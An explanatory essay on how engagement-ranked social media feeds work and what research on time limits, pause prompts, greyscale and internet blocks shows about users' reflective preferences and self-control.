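# Do self-limiting features show that recommender systems can serve users' reflective preferences?

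## What are self-limiting features, and what would they have to show?

Self-limiting features are tools that a social media platform provides to remind, help or force its users to spend less time on it. Familiar examples include break reminders, daily time limits and night-time blocks. The platforms that offer them run on recommender systems, which are programs that choose and order the items each user sees, usually by predicting how that user will respond. The predicted responses are mostly forms of engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as watching, clicking, liking, commenting and returning.

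The same company offers a feed that it tunes to hold attention and a tool that helps people stop scrolling. If a platform helps people stop when they have decided to, perhaps a system that ranks by engagement can serve what people want when they think it over. Whether that follows depends a good deal on how the ranking works.

### How an engagement-ranked feed works

A large platform has far too many posts to score on every visit, so the software first narrows them to a shortlist of candidates, typically a few hundred according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. In the main feed of X (formerly Twitter), candidates come from accounts the user follows and from a similarity search across everyone else's posts, according to the documentation for the feed's published code (X, 2026). Filters then drop duplicates, old posts, posts the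 user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked.

Next, a machine-learning model estimates how likely the user is to respond to each candidate post in each of fifteen ways. These include liking, replying, reposting, lingering over the post, pressing "not interested", muting or blocking the author, and reporting the post. The model uses the user's own history. Roughly, it estimates how similar people have responded to similar posts.

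The software then turns the estimates into a single number:

score = Σᵢ wᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

P(actionᵢ) is the predicted probability of response i, and wᵢ is the weight the company gives that response. Likes and shares have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. After some adjustments, for instance to stop one author from filling the screen, the software sorts the candidates by score and shows the top of the list. The weighted sum is roughly the system's ranking objective, meaning the quantity it maximises when it orders items. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022) describes the same kind of sum as the main part of the formula on most platforms, though the inputs differ. YouTube, for example, has ranked videos by how long it expects a person to watch.

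*X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, August 2026) relayed a reading of X's code in which a like was worth about 0.5 points, a reply 5, and a share by copying the post's link 20. To illustrate the effect of these weights, suppose one video teaches bicycle repair and another shows two drivers shouting at each other in a car park. The probabilities below are invented.

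| Response | Weight | Repair lesson: probability | Repair lesson: points | Car park quarrel: probability | Car park quarrel: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.05 | 4% | 0.02 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.05 | 6% | 0.30 |
| Copied link | 20 | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1% | 0.20 |
| Score | | | 0.20 | | 0.52 |

The quarrel ranks first, although the user is more than twice as likely to like the repair lesson. Real probabilities are mostly much lower than these, and X keeps adjusting its weights. According to one user's reading of the code (Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*), the weight on a like had risen to 0.708 by early December 2026. That change alone would not alter the order here.

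The system records whatever the user does next. A reply to the quarrel joins the history the model uses for its next predictions, and engineers train later versions on the accumulated records of all users. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay calls this behavioural record "the fuel of the recommendation engine". But someone who replied in irritation, and wished ten minutes later that they had gone to bed, leaves the same record as someone who enjoyed the argument.

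Companies have a practical reason to work this way. They may well care whether users are still happy with the product in a year, but that goal doesn't help an engineer decide which post to show someone now. Engagement does, because it provides feedback on every post within seconds. It also tracks revenue. Another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute points out that session length, engagement and daily return visits measure the attention that platforms sell to advertisers.

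### What people want, now and on reflection

Behaviour is often a fair guide to what people want, but not always. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) give the example of a party guest who eats nearly all the potato chips in a bowl within reach. A host who goes by behaviour will conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that the host moves it to another table.

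Reaching for the next chip expresses a momentary preference, which is what a person is inclined to do at the moment of choice, whether or not they endorse it. The guest who hopes somebody moves the bowl has a reflective preference, which is what a person wants after thinking it over and endorses as a guide to their own conduct. The two need not conflict. If the bowl had held salad, the guest might have been glad of a refill both at the time and the next morning. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective preference as what the person really wants, though some philosophers would disagree.

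Economists' standard explanation for the conflict is present bias. People give extra weight to immediate costs and benefits, and so reverse their plans when the moment comes. Suppose that another half hour of videos at midnight brings 6 units of pleasure and causes 10 units of tiredness the next day, and that a person gives anything not immediate half its weight. At noon, both the pleasure and the tiredness are in the future, so they count as 3 and 5, and the person plans to stop at midnight. At midnight, the pleasure counts in full but the tiredness still counts for half, so the person compares 6 with 5 and keeps watching, although neither the videos nor the tiredness has changed. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) describe self-control problems in much the same way, as cases in which people intend to cut their future use and then fail to follow through.

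A person who foresees the reversal can use a commitment device, an arrangement that restricts their own later choices. Asking the host to take the chips away is one, and a self-imposed time limit on an app can be another.

How well a limit restricts a user depends on how hard it is to undo. Users can dismiss or extend a soft limit at once, but they can lift a hard limit only with delay, effort or someone else's consent, if at all. YouTube's timer for Shorts, its feed of brief vertical videos, includes both kinds. An adult who reaches the limit can dismiss the message that appears, but according to PhoneArena's *You can now kill your YouTube Shorts feed with one setting*, a teenager whose parents supervise the account cannot dismiss it.

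However, a hard limit is not always a commitment device. In September 2026, TikTok settled a lawsuit by the state of Alabama and agreed to limit teenagers there to two hours a day unless a parent consents to more (Loupia, 2026, *TikTok va limiter le temps d'écran des ados après un accord*). The existence of this hard limit is not evidence of what teenagers want on reflection, because a state attorney general and the company negotiated it and the teenagers did not choose it.

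### What the features act on

These tools do quite different things, though platforms tend to present them on one settings page under a heading such as "well-being". It helps to sort them by the point at which each one intervenes.

Some self-limiting features provide information without restricting use. TikTok gives users a weekly report of their screen time, and a badge scheme announced with its current "Time and Well-being" page prompts them to look at the report (TikTok, 2025). Phone operating systems have similar dashboards. These reports can help people who have misjudged how long they spend on the app, but people who already know the figure and dislike it learn little from seeing it again.

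Other tools interrupt the user's scrolling. TikTok inserts "Take A Break" videos into the feed, and it has also let users schedule reminders. These reminders were easy to dismiss. TikTok's 2023 help page, *Screen time*, describes one button that dismissed the notice until the next visit to the app and another that postponed it by ten minutes. An interruption makes users choose whether to continue when they might otherwise have scrolled on without deciding. But someone scrolling at midnight still makes that choice while present bias is at work.

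Daily limits and night-time blocks limit how much people use an app. TikTok has both, and calls its night-time block "Sleep Hours". YouTube has a timer for Shorts, and its help page *Set a Shorts feed limit*, current in mid-2026, lists zero as an option, though users can dismiss that limit like any other. When the timer launched, Android Authority's *YouTube's new timer might help shake your Shorts addiction* (2025) noted that Shorts would still appear elsewhere in the app while the main Shorts feed was paused. TikTok users who reach their daily limit see a link to another part of the app, the Time and Well-being page, which has affirmation cards and rain sounds.

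Feed controls are settings and buttons that change what the system recommends, rather than how long the user stays. TikTok lets people customise its main "For You" feed, and many platforms have a "not interested" button. These controls are related to self-limiting features but are not strictly among them, since a person could use them to enjoy the app more and stay longer. They matter because they affect the ranking, which a timer does not. On X, the chance that a user will press "not interested" is one of the fifteen predictions used to score posts. When Twitter released an earlier version of its formula, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* observed that such negative feedback carried a high weight, so a little time spent rejecting posts could improve a person's feed.

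The Alabama settlement contains more than one kind of tool. Besides the two-hour limit, it requires TikTok to block teenagers' access between midnight and 6 a.m. and to offer them a feed without personalisation, according to El Punto Crítico's *Limita TikTok tiempo diario en cuentas juveniles* (2026). The night block restricts when teenagers can use the recommender but doesn't change how it works. The unpersonalised feed, for teenagers who choose it, selects content without personal predictions.

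### Four links between the tool and the feed

To get from "this platform offers a time limit" to "this platform's recommender can serve reflective preferences", four things have to be true:

1. Users hold a reflective preference that differs from what they do on the platform.
2. The feature lets them act on that preference.
3. The firm supplies a version that works.
4. The recommender system then pursues that preference when it chooses and orders items.

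Each can fail while the others hold, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

Complaints are weak evidence of a gap between behaviour and reflective preference, because it is easy to tell a survey that one ought to spend less time on the phone. The evidence is stronger when people make a plan and then break it, or when they accept a restriction that only makes sense if they expect to break their plan. Allcott and colleagues conclude from an experiment that many people use more social media than they would like, but they also find large differences between individuals. Some people watch for two hours and are content. The gap may also be about what people watch. A person might want to spend the same hour on more bicycle repair and fewer quarrels, and they can't indicate that by setting a daily limit.

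Users' behaviour shows whether the feature lets them act on the preference. If they set a limit but dismiss it every night, they are still acting on the momentary preference, and the setting records only an intention. The natural test is to offer a limit to a randomly chosen group and compare their later app use with that of people who weren't offered one. Even a clear drop needs careful interpretation, because people may move to another app or to a part of the same app that the limit does not cover.

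Even a successful test may reveal nothing about platforms, because someone else may have built the tool. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, the researchers supplied the limit, not a platform. Such a result can show that people want a working limit and benefit from one. What the firms offer has to be examined separately, including details such as where the setting is and whether it is on by default. To find YouTube's timer, for example, a user has to open the app's "You" tab, go into the settings, find "Time management" and then pick the Shorts limit.

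Drawing a conclusion about the recommender from a working limit is a different kind of step, because a time limit can operate without any change to the ranking objective. If the user choosing between the two videos has a hard limit of thirty minutes, the quarrel still scores 0.52 and the repair lesson still scores 0.20. The limit determines when the list ends but not what the formula puts on it. A company could also rewrite its weights to favour what users say they value without ever offering a timer.

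A limit can affect the ranking indirectly. If people stop scrolling after midnight, the system no longer collects data on what they do then, and its predictions may shift towards what they respond to at lunchtime. They might even prefer the resulting feed. But a feed can match someone's reflective preferences by accident. One test is whether the feed would change if their preferences changed but their behaviour did not. Suppose someone decides they have had enough of quarrels but keeps replying to them. If the ranking score consists only of predicted replies, likes and shares, their feed stays the same. For the feed to change, the decision has to enter the system through a feed control, a survey answer, or a ranking objective that includes something besides engagement.

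## Do people cut their use when they are given a limit that works?

Many do, at least when somebody helps them set it up. In 2020, Allcott and colleagues gave a time-limit tool to a randomly chosen group of American smartphone users. Over the next twelve weeks, that group spent 22 minutes a day less on six popular apps than people without the tool. In their 2022 paper in the *American Economic Review*, they also estimated that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use. That estimate comes from a model and depends on more assumptions than the 22-minute figure, which they measured directly.

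### What overriding a limit has to cost

Present bias explains why some limits work and others don't. Suppose that another half-hour of scrolling brings 10 units of pleasure now and causes 14 units of tiredness tomorrow, and that the person gives anything in the future 0.6 of its full weight. Tonight they compare 10 with 8.4 (0.6 × 14) and keep scrolling. A day earlier, when the pleasure was also in the future, they compared 6 (0.6 × 10) with 8.4 and wanted to stop.

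Tonight the person values scrolling 1.6 units more than stopping, so a limit holds only if the time, effort or annoyance of overriding it outweighs those 1.6 units. Dismissing a prompt with one tap takes almost no effort, so the person taps and carries on. Apple's Screen Time has this weakness. Users can easily ignore its limits, according to *SwitchTube* (2026), a paper on the design of self-control tools.

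A limit can also be too hard to override. Suppose that on another evening the half-hour is a video call with an old friend, worth 20 units instead of 10. The day before, the person would have compared 12 with 8.4 and wanted to make the call. A limit that nobody can lift would block both the call and idle scrolling. An override with a 5-unit penalty would stop the scrolling but allow the call, because the call is ahead by 11.6 units.

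Making people wait works a little differently. A person who asks for more time has to wait some minutes for the app to open, so the pleasure is no longer immediate when they ask. If the pull of the moment fades quickly enough, they compare 6 with 8.4 again and leave the app shut. Allcott and colleagues give this reasoning in a policy brief of June 2026.

The day before, the person in the example expects the scrolling to leave them 2.4 units worse off, so they would give up something for a limit that prevents it. John describes the demand for commitment devices this way in *When Commitment Fails*, but that demand depends on people foreseeing the problem. Someone who wrongly expects to give tomorrow's tiredness 0.9 of its weight thinks they will compare 10 with 12.6 and stop without help. Laibson (2018) notes that people who are unaware of their present bias would never choose to bind themselves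 unless they got something in return. An experiment that offers voluntary limits can therefore miss some of the people who overuse their phones most.

### How the experiment worked

Between 22 March and 8 April 2020, Allcott and colleagues advertised on Facebook and Instagram for US residents aged 18 to 64 who used an Android phone. The advertisements did not hint that the study was about phones or social media. Participants installed an app called Phone Dashboard, which a software company wrote for the experiment. Every five seconds while the screen was on, it recorded which app was open, but not what the person was viewing in it. The study excluded iPhone users because outside developers could not build the same functions for iPhones.

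The researchers focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these six, out of 333 minutes of total phone use. The study's term "social media use" covers all six, including time spent browsing any website.

After three weeks of measurement, the researchers randomly assigned two treatments independently, so some people received both and others neither. The final analysis covers 1,933 people.

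About 60 percent of them were in the Limit group. A survey asked these participants how long they would like to spend on each of the six apps per day, then encouraged them to enter those figures in Phone Dashboard. They could choose any limit or none, and nobody paid them for setting one. Changes took effect the next day, so participants could not get more time on an app that day by raising its limit. Phone Dashboard warned them five minutes and one minute before time ran out, then closed the app.

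A further random draw determined whether and how soon participants could extend their time. A fifth of the group could extend it at once, which made theirs a soft limit. Three fifths could extend it after waiting 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and the remaining fifth could not extend it at all. Anyone could also give up the limits permanently, and about 4 percent did. The main results average over all these versions, so they mostly describe hard limits but include some soft ones.

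The other treatment paid people to cut their use. Those in the Bonus group, about a quarter of the sample, could earn $50 for every hour they cut from their average daily use of the six apps over three weeks, up to $150. This is equivalent to $2.50 for each hour not spent on the apps. The researchers announced the bonus three weeks before it began and kept measuring use for six weeks after it ended.

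| Three weeks beginning | Limit group | Bonus group | Bonus group's fall in use (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 April | No limits yet | No bonus yet | |
| 4 May | Limits available | Knows that the bonus is coming | 5 |
| 25 May | Limits available | Earns money for cutting use | 56 |
| 15 June | Limits available | Bonus over | 19 |
| 6 July | Limits available | Bonus over | 12 |

### What people did with the limits

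About 89 percent of the Limit group at some point set a limit tight enough to have cut into their earlier use, and 78 percent still had one in the last three weeks. This is surprising because in the first survey, only 23 percent of participants were moderately or very interested in limiting their apps, and 34 percent were not interested at all.

Some people may have set limits to please the researchers, who had just asked them what their limits should be. That explains less convincingly why most people kept their limits for weeks after the final survey, and it does not explain why they used the apps less.

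Over the twelve weeks, use of the six apps fell by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, compared with the control group. The fall was 24 minutes in the first three weeks and still 19 minutes in the last week, nine weeks after the researchers last guided people through the settings. If the effect had come only from novelty, it would probably have faded faster. But people had planned to cut much more. If they had obeyed every limit, their total phone use would have dropped by about 53 minutes a day from its starting level. They fell short mainly because they kept extending their time.

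Some of the saved time went to other screens. The Limit group spent 12 minutes a day more on other phone apps, where they had been less likely to set limits, and reported spending about 4 minutes more on the six apps on other devices, although this second figure is uncertain. Total screen time may therefore have fallen by only six to ten minutes a day. That could still have been a success for some participants, because in the first survey the average person wanted to use Facebook 22 percent less and spend slightly more time on phone calls, music and podcasts, according to the appendix to Allcott and colleagues' paper.

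After participants had used the tool for three weeks, the researchers also had them choose between keeping it for three more weeks and giving it up for various sums of money. The researchers carried out the choices of a few randomly selected participants, so everyone had a reason to answer honestly. On average, participants would forgo $4.20 to keep the tool. About 58 percent would forgo at least some money, and 20 percent would forgo more than $10. People with no self-control problem would have little reason to pay for a tool that only takes options away.

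Members of the Limit group said less often that they had used their phones longer than intended, lost sleep because of them or had trouble putting them down. The gap between their actual and ideal phone use shrank by about five percentage points. Their scores on a sixteen-question addiction scale improved slightly, by 0.08 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary). Their overall well-being rose by 0.04 standard deviations, which is too little to distinguish from no change. The Bonus group cut its use by more than twice as much, and its well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly through better concentration.

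These reports deserve less trust than the phone records because people knew which treatment they had received. But they are persuasive in one respect, which is that the benefits were larger for people who had more use for limits. On an index combining all the survey measures, the benefits were two to three times as large for people who had wanted to restrict their use at the start of the study, or who had scored high on addiction, as for the others.

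The researchers could not control how Facebook or YouTube ranked posts, so all these results are about how long people stayed, not what the feeds showed them.

### How the model separates habit from self-control

Habit formation and the self-control problems that present bias causes can both lead people to spend more time on an app than they would like, and the two are easy to confuse. Habit formation means that using the app today makes a person want it more tomorrow. This is not necessarily a problem, since someone who learns to enjoy an app also comes to use it more. Allcott and colleagues use the bonus to measure habit formation and the limits to measure self-control problems.

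Their model does not discount the future as the half-hour example does. Instead, it adds an extra pull, called temptation, to every hour of use, but only once the moment arrives. The two approaches make similar predictions. In the main version, a person's daily use is:

x = (ξ + ζs + γ − p) / b

Here x is hours of use per day, ξ is the underlying appeal of the apps, s is the stock of habit from past use, ζ is how strongly habit adds to that appeal, γ is temptation, and p is the price of an hour. The parameter b measures how quickly extra time loses its value, so when b is large, use responds little to price. The stock of habit in each three-week period is ρ(s + x), where s and x are the previous period's habit and use, and ρ is the share that carries over.

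The bonus put a price of $2.50 an hour on use and cut it by 56 minutes, or 0.93 hours, a day. Dividing 2.50 by 0.93 gives a b of about 2.68.

The researchers infer the strength of habit from how much people's use changed after the payments stopped. Use stayed 19 minutes lower for three weeks and then 12 minutes lower for another three, which implies that ρ is about 0.3 and ζ about 3.1. With these values, one extra minute a day over three weeks leads to about a third of a minute more per day in the next three weeks and a tenth of a minute more in the three after that.

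The researchers then use the limits to estimate the size of temptation, assuming that the tool removes it completely. The tool cut use by 24.3 minutes (0.405 hours) a day in the first three weeks, and 0.405 × 2.68 is $1.09. On this estimate, a charge of $1.09 an hour would bring people's use down to what they would have chosen for themselves in advance.

That accounts for only 24 minutes. The rest comes from habit, because when someone uses the apps less for a long time, their stock of habit shrinks, which lowers their use further. At the estimated values, habit adds about $1.31 to the appeal of an hour for each hour of steady daily use, so the long-run b is 2.68 − 1.31 = 1.37. Dividing the temptation of $1.09 by 1.37 gives 0.80 hours, or 48 minutes, which is 31 percent of the original 153 minutes.

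Participants who received neither treatment were offered a small reward for accurately predicting their future use. Their predictions were about 6 minutes a day too low, even though the survey had just reminded them of their recent use. Based on the model, people underestimate their temptation by about a quarter, so most are still aware enough of it to want a limit.

### How firm is the 31 percent?

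Roughly half of the 48 minutes is an observed drop in use, and the rest is a prediction about habits. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that prediction. If habits fade as the model assumes, the effect of the limits should have grown over time. By the model's estimates, a fall of 24 minutes in the first three weeks should have grown to about 33 minutes in the next three, but the measured fall was 22 minutes.

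Allcott and colleagues note this tension and suggest that habits may respond differently to a tool than to a price, or that people may have gradually lost the motivation to keep their limits tight. If the second explanation is right, the long-run estimate could still be sound, since it describes a person without temptation rather than one whose tool is weakening. If the reduction doesn't compound, self-control problems would account for about 24 minutes a day, or 16 percent of use.

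Another important assumption has the opposite effect, making the main estimate too low. The estimate treats the limits as removing all temptation, but people often extended them. The Limit group still said it would ideally have used the phone 9.5 percent less, compared with 15 percent less for the control group. This suggests that the tool removed little more than a third of the problem, so the full problem must be much larger than the drop in use.

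In the appendix, Allcott and colleagues calculate nineteen versions of the estimate. These are some of them, all from the simpler version of the model.

| How the researchers infer temptation | Use due to self-control problems (minutes a day) | Share of starting use |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in use with limits (main estimate) | 48 | 31% |
| Same, after reweighting the sample to resemble US adults | 52 | 34% |
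| Same, allowing for use on other devices | 57 | 38% |
| Same, if limits remove only part of temptation | 123 | 80% |
| Money people would forgo to keep the limits | 62 | 40% |
| Same, if limits remove only part of temptation | 43 | 28% |
| Money people would forgo to have the bonus | 71 | 46% |

The full set of estimates runs from 43 to 127 minutes. Both extremes come from assuming that limits remove only part of temptation. That assumption raises the estimate when the researchers work from changes in use and lowers it when they work from what people would pay. Most of the alternative estimates are above the main figure of 31 percent, which is why the researchers call it conservative. However, nearly all of the alternatives include the same amplification by habit, so their agreement doesn't show whether that amplification is right. Sampling error alone gives the main estimate a range of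 34 to 75 minutes.

Some of the model's other assumptions are harder to check: that use changes linearly with price, that habits decay at a constant rate, and that people choose each day's use without considering how it will affect their habits. The data give some support to the last assumption. Participants correctly predicted that the bonus would have lasting effects, but they hardly cut back in the weeks before it began, when doing so would have made the paid weeks easier. The model also leaves out the effect of one person's use on another's. If people scroll partly because their friends do, the combined effect of self-control problems across a population would be larger than the individual estimates suggest.

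The figure is also an average over very different people, and it does not mean that 31 percent of users are addicted. About a quarter of participants lose less than 10 minutes a day to self-control problems (26 percent in the paper, 22 percent in the 2026 brief). Thirteen percent lose more than 100 minutes. In the first survey, 42 percent of participants said they used their phones the right amount.

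People can use these apps more than they would like without serious harm, and still get a great deal out of them. The researchers value the loss from this extra use, a third of the time on the apps, at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, close to the $4.20 that participants would give up for the tool. In their brief, Allcott and colleagues put the total for all American social media users at about $20.3 billion a year. They compare this with estimates that single platforms provide their American users with benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year.

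### Would other people respond in the same way?

The participants were volunteers recruited through advertisements. Of the 3.3 million people who saw the ads, about 26,000 clicked, and many of those dropped out before the main experiment. The final sample was younger and more female than the adult population, and 67 percent had a college degree, compared with 30 percent of US adults. Reweighting for such differences raises the estimate slightly, but it can't correct for other traits that make people willing to install tracking software and answer surveys for three months.

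The pandemic is a limited concern, although 88 percent of participants said in the first survey that it had increased their phone use. Participants recalled wanting to cut their use by about five percentage points more in 2019 than they did at the time of the survey, so lockdown probably did not create the wish to use the phone less. The effect of the limits also stayed fairly steady between May and July, while daily life was changing a good deal.

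The age of the study matters more. Its six apps did not include TikTok, and short videos have since spread to most of them. *Just One More Clip*, a theoretical paper in economics, argues that short videos intensify present bias because each decision covers less time than the temptation lasts. When each choice covers only the next twenty seconds, all of the pleasure is immediate. If the argument is correct, self-control problems are worse on today's feeds than on those of 2020. The limits might then save people more time, or people might override them more often.

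The study did not include teenagers, who are at the centre of most current disputes about social media. Participants under 30 responded much like the rest, but their average age was 24. In the 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues suspect that self-control problems may be larger among adolescents. They also doubt that voluntary limits would help adolescents as much, because adolescents may not yet have settled views about how much social media is good for them and so may not want a limit.

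Phone Dashboard differed from most of the tools people encounter. It worked from outside the apps, so it covered Facebook, YouTube and everything else on the phone, and the researchers who ran it had nothing to gain from longer sessions. It also came with a survey that showed people the settings and asked them what they wanted. The researchers expect that the effects would have been smaller without that guidance. They write in the brief that most major platforms and devices now have limits, but few people use them, partly because the settings are deep in menus. One option they describe for policymakers is to require better tools and regular prompts to consider setting a limit.

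Weak demand for existing tools remains a puzzle. When the study began, only 5 percent of participants were using any app to limit their phone use, although most of the Limit group would later forgo money to keep the limit feature. The paper suggests that people may not know about the tools, may find them too easy to get around, or may not value the time they lose enough to look for one.

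## Which designs of limit change behaviour, and for how long?

Phone Dashboard closed an app when its time ran out, so it was stricter than most available tools. *Self-Control in Cyberspace* (2019) catalogued 367 apps and browser extensions for controlling device use, and Apple and Google build similar tools into their phones. These tools range from charts of past use to blocks that shut off a phone's internet connection. Stricter tools do not reliably achieve more, because many people never switch them on or soon abandon them, whereas a six-second pause has done surprisingly well.

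### Charts and reminders

Researchers have studied dashboards and other forms of self-monitoring more than any other kind of tool. Of the 32 studies in *Digital Behavior Change Interventions for Digital Overuse*, a 2026 review, ten used self-monitoring and only four blocked or removed anything.

Usage dashboards don't change the options people have when they are deciding late at night whether to keep scrolling. Some researchers expect dashboards to have so little effect that they give them to the control group.

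Reminders at least appear while the person is using the phone. *Active nudging towards digital well-being* tested reminders that used built-in iPhone features and were easy to turn off. The trial compared them with tracking alone among 17 people over seven days and found no significant difference in screen time. Old patterns of use began to return after a few days. The trial was too small to rule out a modest effect, but the result is unsurprising because a reminder takes a fraction of a second to swipe away.

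### A pause before the app opens

The app one sec, from a small independent team, acts earlier. Users choose which apps they want to open less. When they tap one, say Instagram, an animation first guides them through a slow breath, by default for six seconds. Then two buttons appear, one to continue to Instagram and one to close it.

*Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen, 2023) followed 280 users for six weeks. On average, users abandoned 36 percent of their attempts to open an app. They also tried less often over time, making 37 percent fewer attempts in the sixth week than in the first. Together, these two effects reduced actual openings by 57 percent, to about 43 in the sixth week for every 100 attempts in the first.

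Everyone in the study had one sec, so the comparison is with the same people's first week. The reduction could therefore have other causes. For example, people may install such an app after an unusually bad spell, and their use might then have fallen without it. The 57 percent reduction is also in openings, not minutes, although one sec's research page describes it as a reduction in "app usage".

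In a separate online experiment with 500 people, Grüning and colleagues tested the parts of the design one by one, using real social media videos. The option to dismiss a video had the strongest effect. The waiting time also helped, but a message encouraging people to think about their choice did not.

Such a short wait probably works because people open apps many times a day out of habit, without deciding to, while waiting for a bus or avoiding a piece of work. They don't need a heavy penalty, just a moment to notice what they are doing and an easy way out. If they had weighed the decision first, a six-second wait would be unlikely to put them off half an hour of entertainment.

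The best test of this idea so far is in the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025). In the autumn of 2024, 269 teenagers aged 13 to 17 installed a modified version of the app one sec on their iPhones. For two weeks they used social media as usual, averaging 3 hours and 19 minutes a day. The researchers had randomly assigned them to three groups, and each group then faced a different obstacle for four weeks.

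The waiting group had to wait through the six-second breath every time they opened a social media app. The planning group had to set a slider to how long they intended to stay, up to 45 minutes. The reflection group answered two questions, about why they wanted to open the app and how they felt, but only every fifth time they opened it.

| Change from the first two weeks | Planning group | Waiting group |
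|---|---|---|
| Share of openings abandoned at the prompt | 23% | 28% |
| Number of sessions | −38% | −59% |
| Average length of a session | +27% | +40% |
| Time on social media per day | −31% | −36% |

The button to turn back appeared only after the six seconds had passed, so the teenagers in the waiting group who turned back had already sat through the wait required to open the app. The table also shows that people who open an app less often stay longer each time, so a fall in openings overstates the time saved.

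The reflection group's use hardly changed, but this doesn't prove that questions are useless, because they appeared a fifth as often as the other prompts. The trial had no group without prompts, and the reflection group helps make up for that. If the approach of winter or school exams had caused the fall in the other two groups, the reflection group's use should have fallen too. A later analysis of the same data, *Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence*, reports slightly larger reductions of 33.8 percent for planning and 38.0 percent for waiting.

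Heavy users cut back the most, by 37 percent with planning and 42 percent with waiting. In the planning group, teenagers with poor self-control reduced their use by 36 percent and those with good self-control by 25 percent. This would be expected if the prompts supplied some of the control that people lacked. In the waiting group, self-control made little difference to how much teenagers cut back.

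Only 5 percent of the teenagers in the planning group and 10 percent of those in the waiting group described the experience as negative, mainly because they could not reply to friends quickly. Neither the teenagers' satisfaction with social media nor their well-being changed.

### Limits that people can dismiss

An ordinary time limit shows a message only after people have started, and they can press a button to carry on. By then they are in the middle of something enjoyable, so stopping should be harder than not starting.

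Members of the Danish planning group saw a second prompt if they stayed longer than they had planned. To continue, they had to complete a small task, such as waiting six seconds or tracing a pattern with a finger, and set a new limit. They stopped 43.5 percent of the time, which suggests that a limit can end many sessions even if it is easy to pass. They turned back less often at the first prompt, about 23 percent of the time, but the comparison isn't quite fair because by the second prompt they had already had the visit they planned.

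However, the second prompt appeared in only about one session in ten, and on average people used 27 percent of the time they had allowed themselves. Most of the planning group's reduction therefore probably came from having to pause and choose a limit at the start of a session.

In *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App*, Mertens, Brockmeier and colleagues (2026) tested dismissible limits on their own. They randomly assigned 70 iPhone users to a control group or to use Wellspent, an app that covers the screen with a personalised reminder when a session exceeds the user's own limit. The user can then quit or continue. Over three weeks, people with the app spent less time on the social media apps that troubled them most. But a follow-up paper, *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes*, found that they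 did not improve significantly on a questionnaire about problematic social media use, or feel more able to control themselves. At least one member of the research team is affiliated with the company that makes Wellspent.

Switching phones to greyscale reduced screen time immediately, while setting time limits had a smaller and more gradual effect, in a trial reported in *Digital Strategies for Screen Time Reduction* (Zimmermann and Sobolev, 2023). A separate group tested each method, and a control group only tracked its phone use. The 112 participants were students, and the trial lasted three weeks, according to an earlier version, *Digital Nudges for Screen Time Reduction* (2020).

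Greyscale makes the phone duller without blocking anything. Suppose it lowers the pleasure of half an hour's scrolling from 10 units to 8. Someone who counts the next day's tiredness as a loss of 8.4 units would then go to bed instead of scrolling. A time limit works only if people obey it each night, whereas greyscale keeps working until someone turns it off. The students used their phones less, but their well-being and grades did not improve in the short term.

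A voluntary limit also works only if people turn it on. In *Self-control and demand for commitment in online game playing*, Acland and Chow (2025) offered players of an online game tools to restrict their own play. About a quarter of the players used them, and the typical user did so about 60 percent of the time. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, where a survey guided people through the settings, nearly nine in ten set a meaningful limit. The gap is a rough indication of how much such guidance could matter.

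### Lockouts and full blocking

A lockout shows the same message as an ordinary limit but has no button to continue, so it blocks worthwhile use as well as idle scrolling. Instagram has both messages from friends and endless videos, and several one sec users complained that even a short pause got in the way of the messages.

Designers have looked for a level of strictness that people will tolerate. *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse* (Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work on GoalKeeper, a research app that blocked phone use with varying strictness. Its designers found that light restrictions best balanced effectiveness with a tolerable experience. In other experiments, people had to type random digits or turn a physical crank to get what they wanted from their phones.

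Lockouts can also be part of a larger programme. EMJ's *Scrolling Less, Living More* reports a 16-week trial of time limits, incentives and text messages, alone and together. Some combinations cut adults' leisure screen time by up to two hours a day, but that figure does not isolate the effect of the lockout.

The commercial app Freedom goes further and can block all internet access on a phone, over both Wi-Fi and mobile data. Calls and text messages still work, and the person can still go online on other devices. Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues recruited 467 American and Canadian iPhone users who agreed to block their phones' internet access this way for two weeks (*Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, 2025). A randomly chosen half started at once. The rest served as a comparison group for the first two weeks, then blocked their access for the next two.

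Of the people who agreed to set up the block, only 266 did so, and only 119, about a quarter of those who had agreed, kept it on for at least ten of the fourteen days. At the start, 83 percent of participants had rated their motivation to use their phones less at five or more out of seven. The researchers paid them whether or not they kept the block on, so the result is a fair indication of how many motivated volunteers will tolerate such a strict block.

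Average screen time still fell by about half in the group that started at once, from 314 to 161 minutes a day, while the comparison group went from 336 to 322. These averages include people who failed to keep the block on, but not the roughly one-third of participants who did not complete all the surveys. Those participants had poorer mental health to begin with.

Participants also reported better well-being (by 0.45 standard deviations) and mental health (0.56), and did better on a five-minute test of sustained attention (0.23). Castelo and colleagues used the standard deviation of individual changes rather than of scores, so these effects can't be compared with the 0.04 that Allcott and colleagues found for well-being.

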